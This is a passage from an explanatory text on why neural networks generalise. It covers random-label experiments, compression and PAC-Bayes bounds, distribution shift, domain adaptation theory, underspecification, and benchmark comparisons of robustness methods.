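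Rademacher complexity measures flexibility on the particular inputs in a sample. For functions with outputs of −1 or 1, it is

E[max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)],

where each σᵢ is a random label, −1 or 1 with equal probability. The expression in brackets is 1 if some function reproduces the random labels perfectly, and close to 0 if none does much better than chance. In the standard bound for two classes, the risk exceeds the training error by at most the average Rademacher complexity plus the margin of a held-out test. A set of functions that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, which makes the bound vacuous.

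### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran essentially this test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and replaced the labels of its 50,000 training images with random ones. They then trained several standard networks without changing the training settings. One, a small version of the Inception image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, matched every random training label. It classified 9.78% of the test images correctly, about the same as guessing.

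When trained on the true labels, the same network again fitted every training image, but it also labelled 85.75% of the test images correctly. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks even fitted images made entirely of random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, another version of Inception matched 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

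The gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 percentage points with random labels and about 14 with true labels. A bound that depends only on the set of functions, the images and their number has the same value in both cases. Because it must allow for the 90-point gap, it cannot give a useful limit for true labels or explain why the gap there is smaller.

Engineers restrict networks through regularisation, a group of techniques that discourage complicated fits, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. With regularisation on, Inception still matched about 90% of the random labels on ImageNet, although AlexNet failed to fit random labels when trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Regularisation also improved Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only modestly, from 85.75% to 89.05%.

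Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to reproduce any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights. The smallest network they tested on CIFAR-10 had 1.2 million.

### A theorem that covers almost every network

In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) proved with a single theorem that networks of nearly all standard designs, if their size is fixed, cannot keep fitting random labels as the data grow without limit. The theorem covers networks built from operations that are "definable in an o-minimal structure". Roughly, such operations can bend and jump but cannot oscillate forever. Any set of real numbers they define consists of finitely many points and intervals. The sine function on the whole line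 fails this condition because it crosses zero infinitely often.

For each architecture of this kind that sorts inputs into two classes, there are constants C and K such that

N ≥ C·(K + ln(1/δ))/ε²

i.i.d. examples are enough for uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error is then within ε of the risk for every setting of the weights, however large the weights are. K depends on the architecture but not on the distribution. The theorem covers ordinary image networks and transformers with inputs of fixed length. It covers recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, only up to a fixed number of steps.

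In the random-label experiment, this means that a sufficiently large training set would have exposed the problem, because the network could no longer have fitted the labels and its training error would have been close to 90%. But Kratsios and colleagues do not give useful values of K, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate a margin for a particular network and data set. K can also grow with the size of the network. The theorem also does not guarantee that good weights exist or that training will find them. When theorists call a network "learnable", they mean that its training error becomes trustworthy with enough data, even if that error is 90%. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that this property is too coarse for choosing between standard architectures.

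### The case against uniform convergence

After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to get smaller bounds by considering only the functions that gradient descent reaches. Several bounds replace the number of weights with measures of the weights' size or of how far they move during training. Some include the product of the layers' greatest rates of change, which is also an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

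Nagarajan and Kolter measured how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained a network with 5 layers of 1,024 neurons to read handwritten digits, stopping each run once it classified 99% of the training images correctly by a set margin. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew in proportion to n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall to about 30% of what it was, while the bounds would grow more than sixfold. In these runs, training updated the weights after every image. The bounds scaled better with larger batches.

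They then proved that in some problems, uniform convergence gives no useful bound however small a set of classifiers it is applied to. In their simplest example, a few numbers in each input determine its class, and the rest, which outnumber the training examples, are noise. Gradient descent produces a linear classifier that uses the informative numbers correctly, but its weights also contain a little of the noise from each training example. This hardly affects its predictions on new data, where the noise points in unrelated directions, so its test error is below some small ε.

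Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a data set exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric, but the classifier almost always gets every example in it wrong. Each training set thus produces a classifier with a different ordinary-looking data set on which it fails completely. Uniform convergence requires measured error and risk to agree for all the classifiers on the same collection of typical data sets, so it cannot exclude these failures. Even if H contains only classifiers that training produces, all with test error below ε, the best possible uniform convergence bound on the gap between measured error and risk is at least 1 − ε.

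Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But when they moved every training point directly onto the other sphere and switched its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. The moved points are only 0.1 from the training points, but random test points almost never fall there. As with adversarial examples, the network can therefore have a low average error and still misclassify points very close to the data.

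The result covers only two-sided bounds, which limit both overestimates and underestimates of the risk, although Nagarajan and Kolter argue that existing one-sided methods also fail in their examples. It leaves open whether uniform convergence can work when engineers use explicit regularisation.

### Double descent

Statistics courses traditionally teach that test error first falls as a model gains parameters and then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a common pattern called double descent, in which test error peaks near the point where the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

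Wilson traces double descent back to work from 1989 and reproduces it with linear regression. When there are more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one is chosen. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero chooses the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. Adding more weights allows solutions with an even smaller sum, and these often predict better.

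The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to its error on new data. A perfect fit to the training data does not reliably indicate high error either, but when labels are noisy, it prevents bounds on the gap between training error and error on new data from shrinking to zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if even the best possible classifier would err on 10% of examples, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it has seen.

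### Bounds based on compression

A more successful approach extends the calculation for the team with 1,000 versions, which gave each version an equal share of the failure probability δ. The shares do not have to be equal. Before seeing any data, choose a positive number P(h) for each possible network h, with a total of at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality with failure probability δ·P(h) gives a margin for each network, and the probability that any of these margins fails is at most the sum of δ·P(h), which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

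R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. R̂(h) can now be the training error, and the engineers can have found h by any method. P is called a prior, but the bound holds even if P doesn't describe the world, though a badly chosen P makes it loose.

File sizes provide a convenient prior. Suppose a coding scheme, fixed in advance, stores each network as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. The values 2^(−C(h)), where C(h) is the length of the string for h, then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as P(h). The margin becomes

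√((C(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. With 10 million training examples, its margin is about 23.5, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the same model can be compressed to 10⁶ bits, or 125 kilobytes, the margin is about 0.19. The margin is below 1 only if the model, as stored, takes up fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

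Unlike VC dimension, this bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and almost no such list can be shortened. Any network that reproduces the list from the images therefore needs about as many bits, so its margin is at least 1.07. A network that has learned a real pattern may need far fewer bits. Wilson reports that, for a network with millions of weights, Lotfi and colleagues obtained an upper limit of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error rate, which holds with 95% probability.

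PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to networks with random weights. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Training produces a distribution Q over networks instead of a single one, and the bound limits their average risk:

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[R̂(h)] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q, measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. If a whole region of weights works equally well, Q can spread across it, which makes KL(Q‖P), and therefore the bound, smaller than if Q specified each weight exactly.

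### From a compressed network to the original

These bounds usually apply to a compressed or randomised network, but engineers often want to use the original. Bazinet and colleagues bound the risk of the original network f using a surrogate h, a second network that has a good bound of its own. The risk of f is at most the risk of h plus the probability that the two networks disagree. Estimating that probability requires fresh examples, but they can be unlabelled.

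They applied several methods to ResNet18, an image network that misclassified 5.84% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Each of the following limits holds with 99% probability:

| Method | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 3.8 × 10²¹% |
| Partition of the input space | 90.6% |
| Surrogate with a compression bound | 35.1% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 17.4% |

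Random guessing has an error rate of 90%, so only the surrogate methods are informative. But Hoeffding's inequality alone, applied to a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, gives a limit of about 7.4% at the same confidence.

The compression result also depends heavily on held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogate on half of the training set, then used the other half to learn a small update and calculate the bound. The best bound came from an update of only about 0.03 kilobytes, which improved the network marginally if at all, so the second half of the data served almost as a test set.

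### Bounds for language models

Researchers have extended these methods to language models, which raise two extra problems. Neighbouring words in a text are not independent, and the usual loss has no upper limit. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) handles the dependence by sampling whole stretches of text, and limits the loss by mixing a little uniform probability into the model's predictions.

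Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal studied the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B without changing their weights. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The penalty in the researchers' error bound depends on the number of features the model uses across the data, not on its number of weights. With about 50,000 text samples, the bound became better than the value for random guessing. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the unchanged model would give a tighter bound, but their purpose is to connect the model's performance with its internal structure.

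In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang extended compression bounds to a common method of training models to reason, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In this method, models learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions and programming tasks. The researchers started from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. They first trained a "teacher" with a conventional set of additional weights. They then trained a "student", which had very few adjustable numbers, to imitate the teacher, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. On average, the student's update was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's.

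The penalty in the bound depends only on this update, because the base model is fixed in advance. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's in four areas: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, each with 439,000 to 2.5 million problems. So the bounds show, with 95% probability in each area, that what the student learned carries over to new problems of the same kind.

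The guarantee covers the student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance. When Zhu and colleagues applied conventional additional weights directly to the same base model, the bounds were vacuous at every level of rounding they tried. They have not shown that much larger models can be compressed this strongly without losing accuracy. The proof also requires the base model to be independent of the training problems. Some of those problems came from public collections, and the bound would not strictly apply if the base model had already been trained on them.

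### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Wilson argues that existing theory already explains why large networks predict well. Wilson's polynomial with penalised higher-order terms can also fit pure noise perfectly, as the networks did in the random-label experiment. A flexible set of functions combined with a preference for simple ones therefore accounts for behaviour that seemed peculiar to deep learning. Compression bounds, whose basic form is decades old, make this explanation precise. In Wilson's view, the random-label experiment showed only that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity were the wrong tools.

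Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this explanation is incomplete. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a whole set of functions to a small gap between training error and risk, whatever the distribution. The newer account relies instead on the simplicity of the individual function that training selects, which depends on the language of description. The same function can have a short file under one coding scheme and a long file under another. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that some compression bounds are non-vacuous, but they point out that these bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem.

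This objection weakens compression as an explanation more than as a guarantee. The bound is true for every distribution, although it is small only for some. An engineer who wants a guarantee can compress the trained network and calculate the margin, without assuming in advance that the network will be compressible. Explaining why networks trained on photographs or text are so often compressible requires a further argument.

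Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, look for that argument in the data. Classical theory places no restriction on P, so its bounds must cover distributions on which learning is hopeless. Natural images are much more orderly, because brightness usually changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edges, in a pattern that looks similar at different scales. Batterman and Woodward argue that gradient descent tends to find functions suited to this structure, and that networks may fail to learn when the data lack it.

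In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a theory modelled on physics, which they call learning mechanics. They agree that a preference for simple functions is an important part of the answer, but they want to derive it from the training process and the structure of natural data. They aim to predict average behaviour accurately rather than prove worst-case bounds. Engineers already use some results of this kind. For example, they can find a good learning rate (the size of each training step) on a small network and transfer it to a much larger one.

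Such a theory might predict a network's error far more accurately than any bound in this section, but it would rely on assumptions about the data, and its predictions could fail where those assumptions are false. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down in some small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Distribution-free bounds are loose, but they avoid that risk, so a better explanation of deep learning would not replace them.

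### The same distribution, before and after

All these bounds, from the held-out test to compression, assume that the examples are i.i.d., and they limit the risk under the distribution that produced those examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption a substantial one about the uniformity of nature, but not one on which the two sides in the debate over generalisation disagree. The derivation of the held-out bound uses it in the first step, where each loss has mean R(f) because each example comes from P.

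The road-sign network's limit of 2.2% therefore holds for the original mixture of day and night images but not for the new routes, and adding more test images from the original mixture would not change that.

Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds apply only when the problems in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. They also exclude non-stationary environments, such as online tools that change after the model has learned to use them. They do give a bound for a new distribution, but it requires a labelled sample from that distribution that was not used to choose the model. This bound has no penalty for the model's size, and its margin is proportional to one divided by the square root of the sample size. It is the held-out test again, so engineers can run it only once they have labelled examples from the new conditions.

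## What happens when the distribution changes?

Engineers often have to decide whether to use a network in new conditions before they have any labelled examples from those conditions. They can reason only from the old data and assumptions about how the old and new conditions relate. Which assumptions are reasonable depends on what has changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint probability of an input x and its correct answer y splits into factors in two ways:

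P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y | x) = P(y)·P(x | y).

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. The common types of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, when a delivery company starts driving at night, its cameras record darker images, but the correct label for a stop sign is still "stop sign".

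In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. Take a network that flags 90% of scans from people with a disease and 10% of scans from people without it. At a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of the flagged patients have it. In a screening programme where 1% of people have it, the network correctly flags 0.9% of everyone screened and wrongly flags 9.9%, so only about 8% of the flagged people have the disease, even though the network's error rate is 10% in both places.

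In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. This happens to a spam filter when people start to treat as spam a kind of newsletter they used to welcome. The messages are the same as before, so the change can't be detected from unlabelled data.

Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. A new hospital may have different scanners, a different share of sick patients, and doctors who define a disease differently.

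### A changed mixture

The road-sign network's average error rose on its new routes only because the mixture of day and night images changed. A pedestrian detector might err on 2% of daytime images and 30% of night images. If 5% of its images are taken at night, its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If half are taken at night, its average error is 16%.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten data sets for testing models under realistic shifts, describes such changes in general terms. Each domain d, such as a time of day or a hospital, has its own distribution P_d and makes up a share q_d of the data. The average error is then Σ q_d·R_d, where R_d is the error in domain d. Engineers who have measured every R_d can calculate the average error for any new shares. It cannot exceed the error in the worst domain, which is 30% for the pedestrian detector.

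That calculation assumes that nothing changes within each domain. It also fails when a new domain appears, such as fog or an unfamiliar hospital, because the sum then includes an error rate that nobody has measured. Koh and colleagues call a change in the shares of known domains "subpopulation shift". They call the problem of predicting well in new domains "domain generalisation".

A published average can hide large differences between domains. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) examined a fake-news detector that was right on 88.65% of Chinese social media posts overall. Its accuracy was 97.37% on military posts but 75.00% on science posts.

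### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known limit on error after a shift. Let P be the old distribution, Q the new one, and H a set of models that sort inputs into two classes. Every model h in H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

R_P(h) is the model's error under the old distribution, which engineers can estimate from a held-out test.

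The term ½d(P, Q) measures the distance between the distributions. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of inputs from P and some fraction of inputs from Q, and ½d is the largest difference between these fractions for any pair. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so engineers can estimate ½d from unlabelled data if H has a finite VC dimension. In practice, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The distance is small if the classifier does no better than chance, but if it separates them perfectly, ½d is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

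The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, R_P + R_Q, that any single model in H achieves. It is small only if one model in H does well in both conditions.

For the proof, let h* be the model with the smallest combined error. Under Q, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. That disagreement rate differs between P and Q by at most ½d. Under P, the two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

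The bound can be very loose even when λ is zero. For the pedestrian detector, the share of night images rises from 5% to 50%. If H contains two networks that agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image, ½d is 45 percentage points. The bound is then 3.4% + 45% + λ, or at least 48.4%, while the true error is 16%.

Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new distribution, because one of the two errors it adds together is measured against those labels. Suppose a spam filter's new users receive the same messages as its old users, so the distance between the two distributions is zero. If both groups agree about what is spam, λ can be zero. But if they disagree about every message, a model that classifies a message correctly for one group misclassifies it for the other, so λ is 1. Unlabelled messages can't distinguish these cases, because they are identical in both.

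According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), researchers used to assume that λ was insignificant and ignored it. The paper's method estimates λ using pseudo-labels, a model's guesses at the correct answers in the new domain, so the estimate is only as good as those guesses. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with a measure of how often the correct rule for one domain gives wrong answers in the other. This avoids the search for a best joint model, but the measure still depends on the new domain's correct answers.

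The distance between the training data and the new data can still be a useful warning. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trained detectors of AI-written text on the output of one language model and tested them on the output of another. The detectors tended to do better when a simple classifier was worse at telling the two models' writing apart (correlation 0.755).

### What no method can do without new labels

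In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) showed that no algorithm that learns from labelled old data and unlabelled new data can avoid the problem of λ in general. They considered three assumptions that might help such an algorithm: that the old and new inputs have similar distributions, that some model in H has a low error on both, and that the only change is covariate shift. If either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success.

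Covariate shift means that the correct answer for each input has not changed. This is a weak assumption because we cannot use it to work out the answer for an input that never occurred in the old data.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples an algorithm needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also described settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, which are often easy to collect. Unlabelled data therefore help, but only with assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

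Even a few labelled examples from the new distribution help. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that gives weight α to errors on new examples and 1 − α to errors on old ones. The weighted error differs from the error under Q by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so the unknown λ matters less as α approaches 1. However, a larger α also makes the result depend more on the few new examples, so chance has a larger effect.

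### Models that differ only in a random seed

How a network behaves in new conditions can also depend on arbitrary choices made during training, because the training data may not favour one behaviour over another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and distinguish it from cases in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. In one such case, a network trained on photographs of skin lesions came to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around some lesions they considered cancerous. Any network that predicted those data as well as possible would do the same.

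D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by training the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights. They compared the copies on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

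The spread was small on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. But the copies made different mistakes. Two of them typically gave different labels to 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects.

Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on photographs from camera types in the training data. On photographs from a camera type missing from that data, their performance varied more than chance would easily explain. Ten copies of a skin-condition network gave weaker evidence of this effect, because sampling noise could account for most of the variation within skin types, although one skin type showed signs of a systematic difference.

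D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times. For each task they studied, they then trained each version further with 20 different random seeds. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test, but their results varied substantially more on most stress tests. In another task, the copies rated how similar two sentences were, such as "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking". The correlation between their ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, although all copies performed the task about equally well.

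D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to one trained model, not to its design or training method. Engineers who retrain a network therefore need to repeat its stress tests, even if its ordinary test accuracy has not changed.

### Accuracy on the line

Even a very small shift in distribution can lower a model's accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels under the same instructions. Every model they tested was less accurate on the 10,000 new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

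The new test was apparently harder because of a subtle difference in how people selected the images. Recht and colleagues could almost restore the original scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a difference of only about one point. If years of work on the original test set had produced models suited to those particular images, the newest models should have lost the most, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less.

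The new accuracy closely followed a straight line, equal to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines in a wider study of more than 3,000 models. After they rescaled the accuracies, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996) for ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for satellite images taken in later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line but not away from it.

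This regularity is much more precise than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues would suggest. If it holds, the model that does best in familiar conditions will usually do best in new ones too. But engineers can't use it alone to predict how far accuracy will fall, because they normally need labelled data from the new conditions to find the line.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes Baek and colleagues' method for estimating accuracy in new conditions. When accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. But the method can fail when networks rely on spurious correlations, patterns that help in familiar conditions and mislead in others. In the paper's experiments, agreement was then higher than accuracy, so the method would overestimate accuracy.

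### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found an exception in tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

Later work suggests that the usual benchmarks make the line look more reliable than it is. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and may then classify any animal on grass as a cow. New photographs will not expose this problem if the cows in them are also on grass. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks have this flaw, because their spurious correlations do not change in ways that would harm a network's accuracy.

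Averages can also conceal the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies coherent groups of examples within widely used benchmarks for which the correlation between accuracy in familiar and new conditions breaks down, although it holds for the data as a whole. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can reverse this correlation, so that models with higher accuracy in familiar conditions do worse in new ones.

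In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested the OLMo2 and OPT language models on several shifted data sets during training, and controlled for performance in familiar conditions. Depending on the model, doing well on one shifted data set sometimes went with doing well on another and sometimes with doing badly. A team that tests a model under one kind of shift therefore cannot assume that the result carries over to others.

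Specialised training can make a language model worse at problems unlike its training data. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a specialised model outperformed a baseline on problems similar to its training data. Its advantage shrank as the problems became less similar in meaning, and it eventually did worse than the baseline.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. When the test examples came from the same data sets as the training examples, one classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time. When they came from data sets left out of training entirely, the figure fell to 91.2%, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs was about 29 times as high.

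For robots, the type of shift matters a lot. *Do What You Say* (2025) tested models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The paper's own method succeeded more than 91% of the time with reworded instructions but only 45% under a severe visual change, which was still the best result of any method tested.

### Larger models and broader data

Larger models trained on more varied data have become considerably more robust to many shifts. For example, D'Amour and colleagues tested both ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. BiT's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 86.2%, about 10 points higher than ResNet-50's. The gap was much larger on the stress tests, where BiT scored 52.0% against ResNet-50's 25.9% on ObjectNet, and 55.5% against 19.7% on heavily pixelated images. Copies of BiT still varied more on the stress tests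 than on the ordinary test, so scale had reduced the errors without removing the underspecification.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that large-scale pretraining has generally improved robustness, but that language models remain vulnerable to many distribution shifts that occur in real products, such as very long inputs and conversations with many turns.

Part of the improvement may come from broad training data that already include the supposedly new conditions. CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web, does well on standard tests of domain generalisation, but *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that it may have been trained on similar data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about web-scale data sets in general. Users still benefit, because a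 model trained on night images works better at night. But if the training data include the test conditions, a high score is weak evidence of how the model will perform under conditions the data lack.

### Importance weighting

Training a network on broader data means that fewer future conditions will be new to it. Researchers have also developed methods for the conditions that are still new, and each method replaces the assumption that the distribution stays the same with a weaker one.

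Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It gives more weight to old examples that will be common in the new conditions:

R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x)·ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

Engineers can estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. Suppose the pedestrian detector's test set has 950 daytime images with 19 errors and 50 night images with 15 errors. If half of all future images will be taken at night, each night image gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each daytime image a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The estimated error is (15 × 10 + 19 × 0.53)/1,000, or about 16%.

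The estimate now depends mainly on 50 images, and one more error at night would raise it by a percentage point. If the old data contain no night images, weighting cannot make up for their absence. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes error bounds for importance weighting that depend on how far apart the distributions are and on the number of old examples. These bounds hold only if P(y | x) is the same in both conditions.

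Reweighting the training data is riskier than using the same weights to estimate error. The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues include pairs of problems that an engineer can't tell apart without labels from the new distribution, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and severely damages it in the other.

### Invariant learning

Invariant learning assumes that some relationship between inputs and answers is the same in every domain, including the new one. For example, a cow can be identified anywhere by its shape, but not by the grass around it. An algorithm with training data from several domains can look for features whose relationship to the answer stays stable across them. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final classifier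 differs between domains.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show that making the features look alike in both domains is not enough. The old inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 above −½. The new inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 below 1½. A model that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is always right in both domains.

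Adding 1 to the old inputs and subtracting 1 from the new ones spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero. But the correct label is now 1 for old inputs above ½ and for new inputs below ½, so a classifier that is perfect on the old data is wrong on every new input. Aligning the features has raised λ from 0 to 1, yet an engineer without labels for the new inputs would see only that the two sets match perfectly and that the classifier makes no errors on the old data.

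Alignment also causes errors when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains. If 10% of slides at one hospital contain tumours and 50% at another, a network whose features have the same distribution at both will flag the same share of slides at each. Its error rates at the two hospitals must then add up to at least 40%.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average error. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the highest error over a set of possible distributions. In its group version, group DRO, engineers divide the training data into groups and the algorithm looks for

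min over f of max over g of R_g(f),

where R_g is the error in group g. The method assumes that future data will be a mixture of these groups, in any proportions. The worst group's error is then an upper limit on the average error. For the pedestrian detector, group DRO would try to reduce the 30% error at night, possibly at the cost of more errors by day. The limit does not cover fog if no group contains fog, so the method cannot protect against changes that nobody thought to list.

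### How well these methods have worked

Koh and colleagues used WILDS to compare CORAL, IRM and group DRO with ordinary training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the ten data sets.

| Task and shift | Ordinary training, familiar conditions | Ordinary training, after the shift | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
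| Genetic changes in cells, new batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use, later years and worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Product reviews, new users (10th percentile) | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Only the comment classifier improved. Its worst group was a known minority in the training data, the situation group DRO was designed for. Even so, accuracy on that group stayed far below the 92.2% average over all comments. CORAL and IRM also helped, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to the extra copies of minority examples that their implementation used.

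These results do not show how often shifts do harm in general, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose data sets with large drops in performance. They left out several real shifts that caused little or no drop, including one between locations in a collection of driving images.

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven data sets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods then available. However, if many benchmarks lack harmful changes in spurious correlations, such comparisons underestimate how well invariant learning can work when those changes occur.

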